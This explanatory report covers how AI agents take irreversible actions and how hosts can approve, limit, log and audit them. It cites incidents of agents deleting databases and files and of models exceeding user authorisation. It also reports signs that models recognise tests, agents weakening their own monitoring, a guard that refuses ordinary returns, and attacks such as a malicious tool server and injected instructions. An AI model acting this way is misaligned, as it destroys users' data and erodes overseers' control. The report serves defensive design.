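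Other cases turned out worse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, which erased months of work and left the show unable to air.

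These cases don't show how often agents cause permanent losses, because reversed deletions rarely make the news. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data-security products, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the uneventful cases.

### How many agent actions are irreversible?

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude judged each call from its context, which could include the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. It classified 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, as ones that "appear to be irreversible". Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

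Claude could judge only what appeared in that context. A call to delete a storage volume can look the same whether or not the provider keeps a copy for 48 hours, so the classification may have missed some permanent losses and counted some recoverable ones as permanent. Some calls may also have had no real effect. Anthropic can't tell, for example, whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place or were simulated. For privacy reasons its staff couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, though they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

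The sample covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Anthropic notes that this work has more weight in the sample because it often involves long series of calls. The share could rise as agents take on more work in customer service, finance and sales, where messages and payments are more common.

The share of calls that are irreversible can also understate the share of tasks that include an irreversible action. Suppose 80 coding tasks make 120 calls each, all reversible, and 80 customer service tasks make five calls each, of which only the last, sending an email, is irreversible. Of the 10,000 calls, 80 (0.8%) are irreversible, but half of the 160 tasks include one.

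Anthropic could not count by task because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session. MCP server operators have the same difficulty grouping an agent's calls.

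## What can be done before an action that cannot be undone?

In Anthropic's sample, fewer than one tool call in a hundred appeared irreversible, so it is practical for a host to handle those few more carefully. It can delay them, try them in a dry run, limit their size or ask a person first. All of these measures have drawbacks, and most work only if the host identifies an irreversible call before sending it.

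### Delays, rehearsals and limits

A mail server can hold an agent's message for ten minutes so that anyone who spots a mistake can cancel it. The delay hardly matters for a newsletter, but it could matter for a warning that a flight has moved to another gate. The hold only helps if a person or program checks the queue, because the message goes out by default.

An agent can draft a message instead of sending it, so that nothing goes out until a person sends it. If a company's agents write 200 emails a day and each takes a minute to read, reviewing them takes more than three hours of staff time a day.

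With soft deletion, the server hides a file immediately and destroys it later, say after 30 days. A company whose agents delete 500 gigabytes a day would be storing about 15 terabytes of deleted files. The agent must have no way to permanently delete the hidden files itself, or one call could still remove everything, as happened with the PocketOS backups.

In a trial run, a tool lists what it would change without changing it. If a user expects a clean-up to remove about 40 files and the trial lists 4,200, something is wrong. The tool's developer has to write this feature, and the list can go out of date if another program adds files before the real run. The real run should therefore change only files on the list.

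A spending limit caps a loss but doesn't prevent it. A limit of $100 per payment doesn't stop ten payments of $90, so the agent also needs a limit on the total. A server without sessions can add up payments by account, which combines payments from several agents, while the host can add them up by task. The drawback is that a legitimate $120 purchase has to wait for someone to raise the limit.

The host can also leave the irreversible step until last, like the pivot of a saga. But the price of a non-refundable ticket may rise while the agent arranges everything else, and if the hotel is non-refundable too, only one of the two purchases can come last.

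### How a person approves a call without a session

A host can ask for approval before it sends a call, based on the tool's name and arguments. But sometimes only the server has the relevant facts, such as how many files a clean-up would delete. Before July 2026, a server could send a question in the middle of a call and keep the call open until the answer arrived. This was awkward for services with many instances, because the answer had to reach the instance that was waiting for it.

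Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* replaces the open call with two independent ones. In an example from Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a user's agent wants to delete three files:

1. The client calls the deletion tool.
2. The server deletes nothing. It returns a result of the type `input_required`, with a question for the user and a string called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to continue.
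3. The host puts the question to the user.
4. The client sends the call again under a new request number, with the same arguments, the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
5. Any instance of the server checks the string and the answer, deletes the files and returns a result of the type `complete`.

In step 2, the server gives its question a label, such as `confirm`, and the client returns the answer under the same label. Körbächer points out that this lets a server send several questions at once.

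The tool should not cause any side effects before the user answers. The user may close the laptop without answering, and under the rules, servers should not assume that the client will repeat the call. If the tool had already deleted a file, it would have done so without approval.

*Multi-Round-Trip Results*, Model Context Protocol's guide to the official Ruby kit, explains that the second call also runs the tool's code again from the beginning. A tool that emailed colleagues about the clean-up before asking its question would email them again after the answer. Developers converting older tools could easily make this mistake, because their code used to pause at the question and continue from there.

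Sometimes the user gives approval outside the host, for instance on a bank's own web page. The server used to notify the client when the user had finished. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July revision removed that notification, and the client now learns the outcome by repeating the original call. If the user is slow, the client may have to repeat the call several times.

According to the Model Context Protocol release announcement, the revision also requires a safeguard that earlier versions only recommended: servers may send the user questions only while processing a request from the client. Every question therefore follows from something the user or the agent started.

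### How an approval is tied to one action

Because `requestState` passes through the client, a faulty or malicious client can change it. Körbächer describes a server that stores its progress there as readable text: step 1, the operation "delete", and files a, b and c. The client changes the step to 2 and replaces the three files with `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. The server resumes at step 2, treats the user's consent as given and deletes that file. Encoding the string in base64, a common way to write data as text, doesn't prevent this, because anyone can decode it, edit it and encode it again.

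MCP therefore requires servers to protect the string's integrity whenever it influences permissions, access to data or the tool's logic. A server can use a secret key to compute a code from the string's contents and attach that code to the string. A client without the key can't produce a matching code for altered contents, so the server can detect the change and reject the string.

The code confirms that the server wrote the string, but not that the approval belongs to this particular call. For that, the server needs more information inside the protected string:

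| What the server includes | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| the account that made the call | another user presenting a leaked approval |
| the tool's name and a hash of the important arguments | an approval for three files authorising the deletion of others |
| a short expiry time | someone using the approval after circumstances have changed |
| a unique number, which the server records once used | the same approval taking effect twice |

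The specification recommends the first three checks, but they don't prevent an approval from being reused. Suppose a user approves a $200 transfer and the approval lasts five minutes. A client that sends the approved call twice in that time passes all three checks, and $400 leaves the account. To prevent this, the server has to record used approvals and share that record across all its instances. Destructive tools therefore still need some stored state, but only for actions that must not repeat.

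The unique number could also serve as an idempotency key. If the reply to the approved transfer gets lost, the client could resend the same call with the same `requestState`, and the server could return the stored result. If the client starts over instead, the user sees the question again and may realise something has gone wrong.

None of these checks proves that a person approved the action. The client reports the answer, and a compromised client can invent one. Approval on the bank's own page is stronger evidence, because the user logs in and answers the bank directly.

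Some agents also run when nobody is available to answer. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes a setting in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, that automatically rejects every question from an MCP server. This is useful in automated pipelines, but tools that depend on the answers can't finish. Körbächer recommends that a destructive tool clearly refuse the call when it can't get an answer, instead of hanging or going ahead.

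### How a host learns which calls are risky

MCP's four hints have deliberately cautious defaults, so a host should assume the worst about a tool that comes without them. Actual programs use the hints in different ways, according to Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*:

- VS Code's Copilot asks the user before running any tool that lacks the read-only hint.
- ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE".
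- Claude Code uses the read-only hint to decide which tools it can run at the same time.

Many servers come without hints, and not every client then assumes the worst.

Because "destructive" doesn't mean "irreversible", a host that relied on `destructiveHint` would ask for confirmation before moving a file to the trash but might not ask before sending an email. If it relied on `openWorldHint` instead, it would ask before sending the email, but also before every web search.

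The proposed `reversibleHint` would indicate whether a tool's effects can be undone. It came up in a community discussion in March 2026, according to Dumbris, and isn't yet part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists four draft proposals, none with reversibility in its title. The group behind the charter can only make recommendations. A fixed hint would also be wrong for some tools because reversibility can change over time. An order, for example, is harder to reverse once the parcel has left the warehouse. One of the four drafts, on preflight checks, could help because it would let a host query the server about a specific call before making it.

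A more basic objection is that an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who had proposed the hints, argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers accept that hints can't enforce anything, but say a company can still base decisions on hints from servers it runs itself. For anyone who needs a guarantee, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and services. They say that in practice most clients trust any server the user has installed.

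A host can rely on a server's warnings more safely than on its reassurances. If a server falsely marks a harmless tool as destructive, the host asks one unnecessary question, but if it falsely marks a destructive tool as read-only, the host may skip a necessary one. A host can therefore act on warnings from any server and skip checks only on hints from servers it trusts.

Hints also describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from combining tools. Sending an email is riskier after an agent has read both a confidential file and a web page written by a stranger, because the page may contain instructions to leak the file. All the calls pass through the host, so it has to keep track of these combinations.

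### Blocking calls that have no way back

POLAR scores how well each proposed call could be reversed, using a curator's ratings instead of servers' hints. Before each call that would change something, it works out the current state from the environment's database and the calls already made, not from the model's account of them. It refuses the call if the score is too low or if the curator's rules give no way to reverse it. The check uses no language model, so a user can trace each refusal to a particular rule. But POLAR doesn't simulate the state after the call or test whether the reversal would work.

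Kang and colleagues compared agents with and without POLAR on simulated customer service tasks. The table shows the average score per task, with a maximum of 1:

| Model | Airline, without POLAR | Airline, with POLAR | Retail, without POLAR | Retail, with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
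| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The retail scores probably fell because POLAR refused ordinary requests. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them, because the curator's rules treated both as effects outside the system. In the airline tasks, it mostly blocked cancellations and changes to reservations. A rule against irreversible actions can therefore block a compensating action needed after a failed trip, such as a cancellation, because the agent may not be able to undo that either.

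The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline rules contained none, so this version refused almost every change, yet it raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perhaps weak models make so many wrong changes that refusing nearly all changes helps. The two versions ran separately, so the small difference means little, but the test provides no evidence that searching for a way to undo changes worked better than refusing almost all of them.

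Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, would have companies classify actions in their policies instead of calculating a score. The five "planes" are a central layer that makes decisions and four that carry them out, covering networks, identities, devices and data. A policy would put each action into one of three classes, illustrated here with the trip:

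| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Compensable | a hotel booking with free cancellation |
| Partially compensable | a flight booking with a $50 cancellation fee |
| Non-compensable | an email to the traveller |

The policy would have to explicitly permit any action that cannot be compensated for. Besides allowing or refusing a call, the central layer could pause the agent, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions, rewrite the call, wait for some condition or roll back earlier steps. For example, it could rewrite a call that sends an email so that the email goes to a colleague for review.

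Tallam also proposes that permission for an action should automatically include permission to compensate for it if the condition for that permission no longer holds. An agent could then cancel a flight after its permission to book had ended, which Zhang's rule of separate authorisation might prevent.

Tallam's prototype of the decision layer takes a few millionths of a second per decision, so most of the work would be writing and maintaining the policies. Tallam hasn't tested the complete design with working agents. Like a fixed hint, a class assigned in advance doesn't account for an action becoming harder to reverse over time.

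### What developers ask of the model itself

Developers also try to make models recognise dangerous actions on their own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, warns that a model might respond to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. OpenAI wanted the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's wishes, ask questions where appropriate and control side effects.

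OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Guidance for agents has to balance caution against usefulness. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. Asking about every folder would be tedious, but an agent that never asked might delete the wrong one.

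OpenAI also trains its coding models for this. Its system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* has a section on avoiding actions that destroy data. OwnYourAI, which summarises the card, lists these scores for avoiding destructive actions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-codex | 0.66 |
| gpt-5.1-codex | 0.70 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-max | 0.75 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | 0.76 |
| gpt-5.3-codex | 0.88 |

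If the score is the share of tests that a model passed, the best of these models still failed about one in eight.

Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, had deleted their files. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes one user who lost nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up and another who lost a live database after the model chose to run destructive tests. OpenAI attributed some of the deletions to a mistake in which the model tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder. Instructions to be careful with destructive actions may not prevent this kind of error, because the model is acting as if the folder were temporary.

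OpenAI reports better results for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared in September 2026. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that the model was significantly less likely in realistic tests to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes another test, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may try to go beyond what the user authorised. Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra in none.

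A model that fails none of 300 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, which would matter to a company whose agents take thousands of risky actions a day. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also told readers to consider signs that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

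Destructive actions were among Anthropic's main concerns about Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted in April 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a guide to the company's findings, explains that Anthropic calls a model "reckless" if it ignores obvious or explicitly stated safety limits while pursuing a user's goal. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. More capable models can do more damage when they go wrong, and their methods are harder to follow. People also have less incentive to supervise a model that usually does well.

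### How many questions will people answer carefully?

Human approval relies on the user's attention, which may fade after many harmless questions. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible gives a sense of the problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 300 change something and eight are irreversible:

| When the host asks | Questions | Questions about irreversible calls |
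|---|---|---|
| Before every call that changes something | 300 | 8 |
| When a detector flags a call, with false alarms on 5% of the other calls | about 58 | 8, if it misses none |
| Before irreversible calls only, with perfect knowledge | 8 | 8 |

Even with the fairly good detector, about six of every seven questions would be false alarms. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls in about 2,700 runs, or roughly two for every three runs, so it would also produce many questions if it asked the user instead of refusing.

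POLAR has a mode that asks for consent, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted. In this mode, the system first searches the user's recent messages for a word of agreement. This means fewer questions for the user, but a "yes" to "Is this your current address?" might count as approval for a refund. MCP's method can avoid this mistake by tying each answer to one call.

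Some evidence suggests that people avoid confirmation prompts. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while large companies want more hints and controls. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that would make many confirmations unnecessary, but only about 17% of users turn it on.

All the Sol deletions that *The Agentic Blast Radius* describes happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox. This suggests that the modes that use a sandbox or ask for approval offer some protection, but the reports come from people who chose to complain, and nobody has counted how many users worked in each mode. People who choose full access may also give their agents riskier tasks.

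These observations show that some users avoid approval questions or switch them off, but not whether users who keep them on read the twentieth question as carefully as the first. Researchers could measure that by inserting a few harmful test actions among ordinary requests and counting how many people approve them.

Until such evidence exists, it seems sensible to ask the user for approval only rarely and to make each question specific. A sandbox can contain mistakes with local files without any questions. A host can also group related actions, such as 12 drafted emails, on one screen. This reduces 12 interruptions to one, but the user may check the first few emails and approve the rest unread.

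## How can someone reconstruct what an agent did?

Approval prompts won't catch every mistake, so someone will sometimes have to work out afterwards what an agent did. When the trip failed because no car was available, the agent cancelled the hotel and the flight, and the traveller got back $650 of the $700. A week later, the traveller asks where the other $50 went. The host, the airline, the hotel, the car company and the card company each have part of the answer. Since July 2026, even calls to the same server no longer share a session identifier.

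### What each entry should contain

The host is the natural place for the main record, because the agent's tool calls pass through it. This record, an effect log, needs the following fields:

| Field | Example for the flight | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | the traveller, who started the task | on whose authority did the agent act? |
| Agent and run | travel agent 3.2, run 8841 | which calls belong to the same task? |
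| Parent step | "book transport", step 2 of the run | what led to this call? |
| Tool and version | `book_flight` on the airline's server, version 5.1 | what carried out the call? |
| Arguments | flight XY123, $400 | what exactly did the agent request? |
| Approval | the traveller accepted this flight and price at 14:01 | who agreed, and to what? |
| Idempotency key | `k-52f0` | is this a new action or a retry? |
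| Result | booking AB7, $400 charged | what happened? |
| Compensation | a later entry that refers back to this one | did anything offset the action? |

The host should write one log entry before it sends a call and another when the result arrives. If the reply is lost, the first entry has no matching result, which correctly shows that the outcome is unknown. RAC's log would mark such a call as failed. The host should also log refused calls, because an agent that keeps trying to delete customer data is worth investigating even if every attempt fails.

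The version matters because a tool can change while its name stays the same. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server offered harmless instructions at installation, then replaced them after its second use with instructions designed to obtain a user's WhatsApp messages. A log of tool names would look the same before and after the switch. Servers should now send their own name and version with every result, but MCP doesn't verify either. The host can also store a hash of the description it gave to the model, which would reveal a change in the instructions but not in the code behind the tool.

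The NSA found in May 2026 that many MCP implementations kept no log at all or only minimal operational data, though it gave no figures. It attributed this to MCP, which offers basic guidance and leaves audit requirements to developers. The agency advises developers to log every tool or model use with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The logs should also help staff detect repeated or malformed requests and failed authorisations, and feed into the organisation's existing security monitoring.

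The NSA also wanted logs to show a traceable sequence of actions "across sessions". Its advice predates the July revision, so the host now has to link those actions with its own run identifier.

### Why a refund must add an entry

A shortened log of the failed trip might look like this:

| Entry | Call | Result | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `book_flight` | $400 charged | |
| 2 | `book_hotel` | $300 charged | |
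| 3 | `book_car` | error, no cars left | |
| 4 | `cancel_hotel` | $300 refunded | entry 2 |
| 5 | `cancel_flight` | $350 refunded | entry 1 |

The missing $50 is the difference between entries 1 and 5. If the host deleted each booking after the agent cancelled it, the log would contain two refunds and no payments. If it also deleted the refunds, only the failed car booking would remain, and nobody could explain the loss from the log.

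A compensation can also be a mistake. If the agent had cancelled a colleague's flight by accident, entry 5 would be the main evidence. A restarted agent can also check the full history to see whether it has already requested a refund, so that it doesn't request another. Accountants keep a full history too, correcting an error with a new entry and leaving the old one in the books.

### How trace context joins the records

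The effect log shows what the host sent and received, but not what the airline did in between. To join its records with those of other companies, the host can pass along trace context, a set of identifiers that travel with each request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that sets many of the web's technical rules, defines the main field, `traceparent`. It has four parts:

```text
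00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

00                                  version of the format
0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c    the trace, shared by all its steps
00f067aa0ba902b7                    the step that sent this request
01                                  whether the sender may have recorded it
```

SEP-414, a Model Context Protocol proposal that became part of the July revision, reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in a request's `_meta` field. `tracestate` carries data for particular monitoring products, and `baggage` carries an application's own labels. Some software, including the official C# kit, already used these names. The maintainers wrote them down because a trace breaks if developers choose different ones. For example, a server that looks for `traceparent` won't find a field called `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`.

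For the flight booking, the identifiers travel as follows:

1. The host creates a trace identifier for the run. It also opens a span, a record of one operation with its own identifier, for the call to `book_flight`.
2. The client sends the call with both identifiers in `traceparent`.
3. The airline's server opens its own span and records the host's span as the parent.
4. The server asks the card company to charge $400. It passes on the same trace identifier but replaces the host's span identifier with its own.
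5. The card company records the charge as a step under the airline's.

Without these identifiers, an investigator has to match records by account, time and amount. Suppose the traveller's employer uses one airline account for all its agents, and three of them bought $400 tickets within the same minute. The booking reference in the host's log identifies the right ticket, but the card company has three identical charges, and its clock may be slightly different. The failed car booking is even harder to trace because it never received a reference. To check whether the rental company had no cars, its staff would have to pick out the request from others sent at about that time.

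With trace context, each company can search for one identifier, and the results fit together:

```text
trace 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c
├─ host: book_flight
│  └─ airline: book_flight
│     └─ card company: charge $400
├─ host: book_hotel
│  └─ hotel: book_hotel
│     └─ card company: charge $300
├─ host: book_car
│  └─ car company: book_car (error)
├─ host: cancel_hotel
│  └─ hotel: cancel_hotel
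│     └─ card company: refund $300
└─ host: cancel_flight
   └─ airline: cancel_flight
      └─ card company: refund $350
```

This, together with the amounts in the companies' logs, answers the traveller's question. The card company refunded $350 because the airline asked it to, so the airline kept the $50. The agent didn't request the wrong amount, and the card company didn't lose any money on the way.

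The Model Context Protocol maintainers say such a trace can appear as a single tree in a monitoring system. That is realistic if one company runs all the services. When several companies are involved, each keeps its own spans, and the investigator has to ask each company for them.

### What a trace leaves out

The specification reserves field names for trace context and sets their format, but clients don't have to send it. Support also varies across the official software kits. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the Python kit, every server built with the kit creates a span for each message, but the operator must install extra software to collect the spans. The client's and server's spans join automatically only if both sides use the kit. The Ruby kit follows the TypeScript kit in passing the fields through without building in a tracing system, according to GitHub's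 *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, the record of the change to the Ruby kit.

The caller supplies the trace identifiers, so they don't prove who sent a request. W3C warns that a malicious caller could forge matching identifiers and make the monitoring data unusable. This is less of a problem within one host than with a `start_task` tool, because the host's software writes `traceparent` and the model normally can't change it. A service may also start a new trace for privacy reasons, which breaks the link at that point.

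Many companies record only some of their traces to save money. W3C gives the example of keeping one in 100. At that rate, a run that deletes a database has a 99% chance of not being recorded. If the host, the airline and the card company each independently kept a random 10% of requests, all three would record the same booking only once in 1,000 times. The last part of `traceparent` lets the caller signal that it may have recorded a request, so that others can do the same, but they are free to ignore it. Sampling is fine for finding slow services, but an effect log has to include every call that changes something.

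MCP also doesn't define when a trace begins or ends. A host might start a new trace for each user message, which could put the bookings and the cancellations in different traces. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for systems that run on Kubernetes, recommends using one trace identifier for all retries, even if the agent changes the arguments or the tool. This would link a restarted agent's second payment to its first if the host had saved the identifier somewhere the restart didn't erase.

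A trace may also contain little detail about each step. The standard attributes of the Python kit's spans include the tool's name and whether the call failed, but not the call's arguments or result. They would show that the agent called `book_flight` but not which flight it booked, so the trace works best as an index to fuller records.

Even a complete trace shows the order of events but not the reasons for them. The tree above shows that the agent cancelled the flight after the car booking failed, but not why it gave up the trip instead of trying another car company. The host can keep the conversation, including any reasons the model wrote down, but a model's account of its own choice may be incomplete or wrong.

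### Who was behind a request?

The final Model Context Protocol specification and its changelog say that clients "SHOULD" identify themselves, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. SEP-2575, the proposal that removed the protocol's handshake, lists `clientInfo`, the client's name and version, as required on every request, but the proposal's page notes that it doesn't reflect later changes. The protocol's guide to the TypeScript kit says that the final revision "demoted" the field. Servers built with that kit accept requests without `clientInfo` but reject a malformed value.

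The change makes little difference to an audit. `clientInfo` might contain "travel-app 1.0", which is the same for every user and agent of that application, and any program can send that value.

Credentials are better evidence, because a server with user accounts can check them on every request. But MCP makes authorisation optional, and the NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication. Even valid credentials identify only an account, which hundreds of people may share. The host usually has the best information about who started a run and which agent carried it out.

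Kube Agentic Networking proposes sending this information in `baggage`, as a user identifier and an agent identifier. A gateway between the agents and the tool servers could then record both, together with the rule that allowed or blocked each call. If no rule allows a call, the gateway would record a refusal by default. Under the proposal, gateways would also use these identifiers to decide permissions and rate limits. That is safe only if the gateway first checks them against something the caller can't invent, such as its credentials.

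### Why MCP is dropping its own log messages

MCP's logging feature lets a server send messages such as "Connection failed" to the client during a call, but the maintainers deprecated it in July 2026. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argues that established tools do this better and that the feature adds work for every client and server. Servers that run on the user's machine should write to standard error, the usual channel for a program's diagnostic messages. For structured records, the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting traces and logs.

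The logging feature still works. It is eligible for removal in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) list of deprecated features, so it should remain in the revision due in March. But a server may send log messages only if the request enables them, and the official TypeScript client doesn't enable them by default.

Model Context Protocol's logging feature was always weak as an audit record. The server controlled what was reported, and the protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids messages that contain credentials or personal information, so the log couldn't have named the traveller. Still, the feature gave remote servers a standard way to send log messages to the host, and the protocol's documentation for the Python kit describes it as "not replaced". With OpenTelemetry, each server's operator decides where its records go. The hotel's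 records go to the hotel's monitoring system, and the traveller's employer sees them only if the hotel agrees to share them.

### What a hash chain can detect

All these records are useful only if nobody has quietly changed them. A hash chain makes changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

```text
h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)
```

Here H is the hash function, `record_i` is the new entry and `h_(i-1)` is the hash of everything before it. A toy version shows the effect. Start from 0, and for each entry multiply the previous value by 3, add the amount in dollars and keep the last three digits. Now suppose someone changes the flight's price from $400 to $40:

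| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight charged | 400 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Hotel charged | 300 | 500 | 300 | 420 |
| Hotel refunded | 300 | 800 | 300 | 560 |
| Flight refunded | 350 | 750 | 350 | 30 |

An auditor who kept the final value, 750, recalculates the chain and gets 30, which shows that the log has changed. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, because with this simple formula a forger could easily find other amounts that end in 750. With a secure function, the auditor can also detect entries that someone has inserted, reordered or removed from the middle.

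Without the auditor's copy of the last hash, someone who controls the log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The host could send its latest hash to an outside company every hour. A forger could then go undetected only when rewriting entries made since the last copy.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the host wrote it. It also can't reveal a call that the host never logged, because the missing entry leaves no gap in the chain.

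OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring, so the log must be kept where the agent can't alter it. A coding agent that can run any command on a computer can edit or delete a log file there. It is safer to keep the log on another machine, managed by a separate program that lets the agent add entries but not change old ones, and to give the agent no other access to it.

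### How a second record exposes omissions

To find calls that the host never logged, someone has to compare its log with a record from another source. The tool server's log is the obvious choice:

| Host's log | Server's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| call and result | the same | the records agree |
| call without a result | completed call | the reply got lost, but the action took effect |
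| call without a result | no entry | the request never arrived, or the server didn't log it |
| no entry | completed call | the host didn't log it, or someone used the credentials outside the host |
| one ticket | two tickets | a software fault, or someone altered a record |

Comparing the number of calls in two logs can reveal unrecorded calls. If the host's log shows 1,000 calls to the airline in a day and the airline's shows 1,003, there are three calls to explain. An agent may have run a script that contacted the airline's server directly, in which case the host would have recorded only that the script ran. Trace identifiers and idempotency keys make it easier to find the three calls.

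The comparison won't reveal a call that is missing from both logs. This is more likely if one company runs both the host and the server, and the agent can write to both logs. The airline may also refuse to share its records, since they include other customers' data. The two companies could instead exchange hashes of the requests, which would show where the logs differ without revealing the rest.

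A gateway can provide a third record by logging the method and tool name in each request's headers. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) requires servers to reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise, a malicious client could delete a file while the gateway's log showed it reading one. The gateway can also log arguments that a tool's developer has selected for copying into headers, such as the ID of the customer whose data the tool will use.

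If the two logs contradict each other, digital signatures can help show which is right. If the host signed its request for one ticket, the airline couldn't later change its copy to two without invalidating the signature. The airline also couldn't deny having confirmed two if it had signed its reply. The NSA recommends signing sensitive messages and including expiry times and replay protection, which MCP leaves developers to add.

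### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging and oversight duties for "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | people must be able to oversee the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it |
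| 19 | providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that books ordinary trips would probably fall outside both lists, while one that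 screens job applications would fall under Annex III.

Article 12 requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The articles don't prescribe trace context, hash chains or a record of every tool call, so a recruitment company could meet the duty in different ways. However, a log that showed only an agent's final shortlist would make it hard to discover that the agent had skipped half of the applications.

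Article 14's right to "reverse" an output also does not extend to undoing an action. A recruiter can easily reject an agent's shortlist, but if the agent has already emailed the unsuccessful candidates, the recruiter can only send a correction.

The requirement to keep logs covers only those under a company's own control, which matters when its agents use other companies' servers. The recruiter has to keep its host's log, but a separate email provider's records may be outside its control, so the recruiter would have to secure access to them by contract.

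### How much to keep, and for how long

A complete log of arguments and results would contain passport numbers, private emails and perhaps medical details. Anyone who broke into it could learn more than they could from any single tool server. But if the host leaves out the arguments, an investigator can't tell which flight the agent booked or what its email said.

By default, OpenClaw, a program for running agents, exports the severity and source of each log message but not its text, which the operator has to enable. Kube Agentic Networking suggests referring to prompts by their hashes. A hash can confirm that a saved prompt is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the prompt from its hash if no copy exists.

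Trace identifiers raise a smaller privacy problem. W3C forbids personal information in `traceparent` and `tracestate`, but even a random identifier lets the airline and the hotel discover that they served the same trip. This partly undermines MCP's principle that servers shouldn't see into one another. The host could use a different trace identifier for each company and keep a list linking them, but an investigator would then need that list to reconstruct the trip.

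Six months of records may also be too little. If an agent books a flight in January for a trip in September, the host could delete the approval before the traveller discovers that the date is wrong. Keeping everything for years would solve this, but European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

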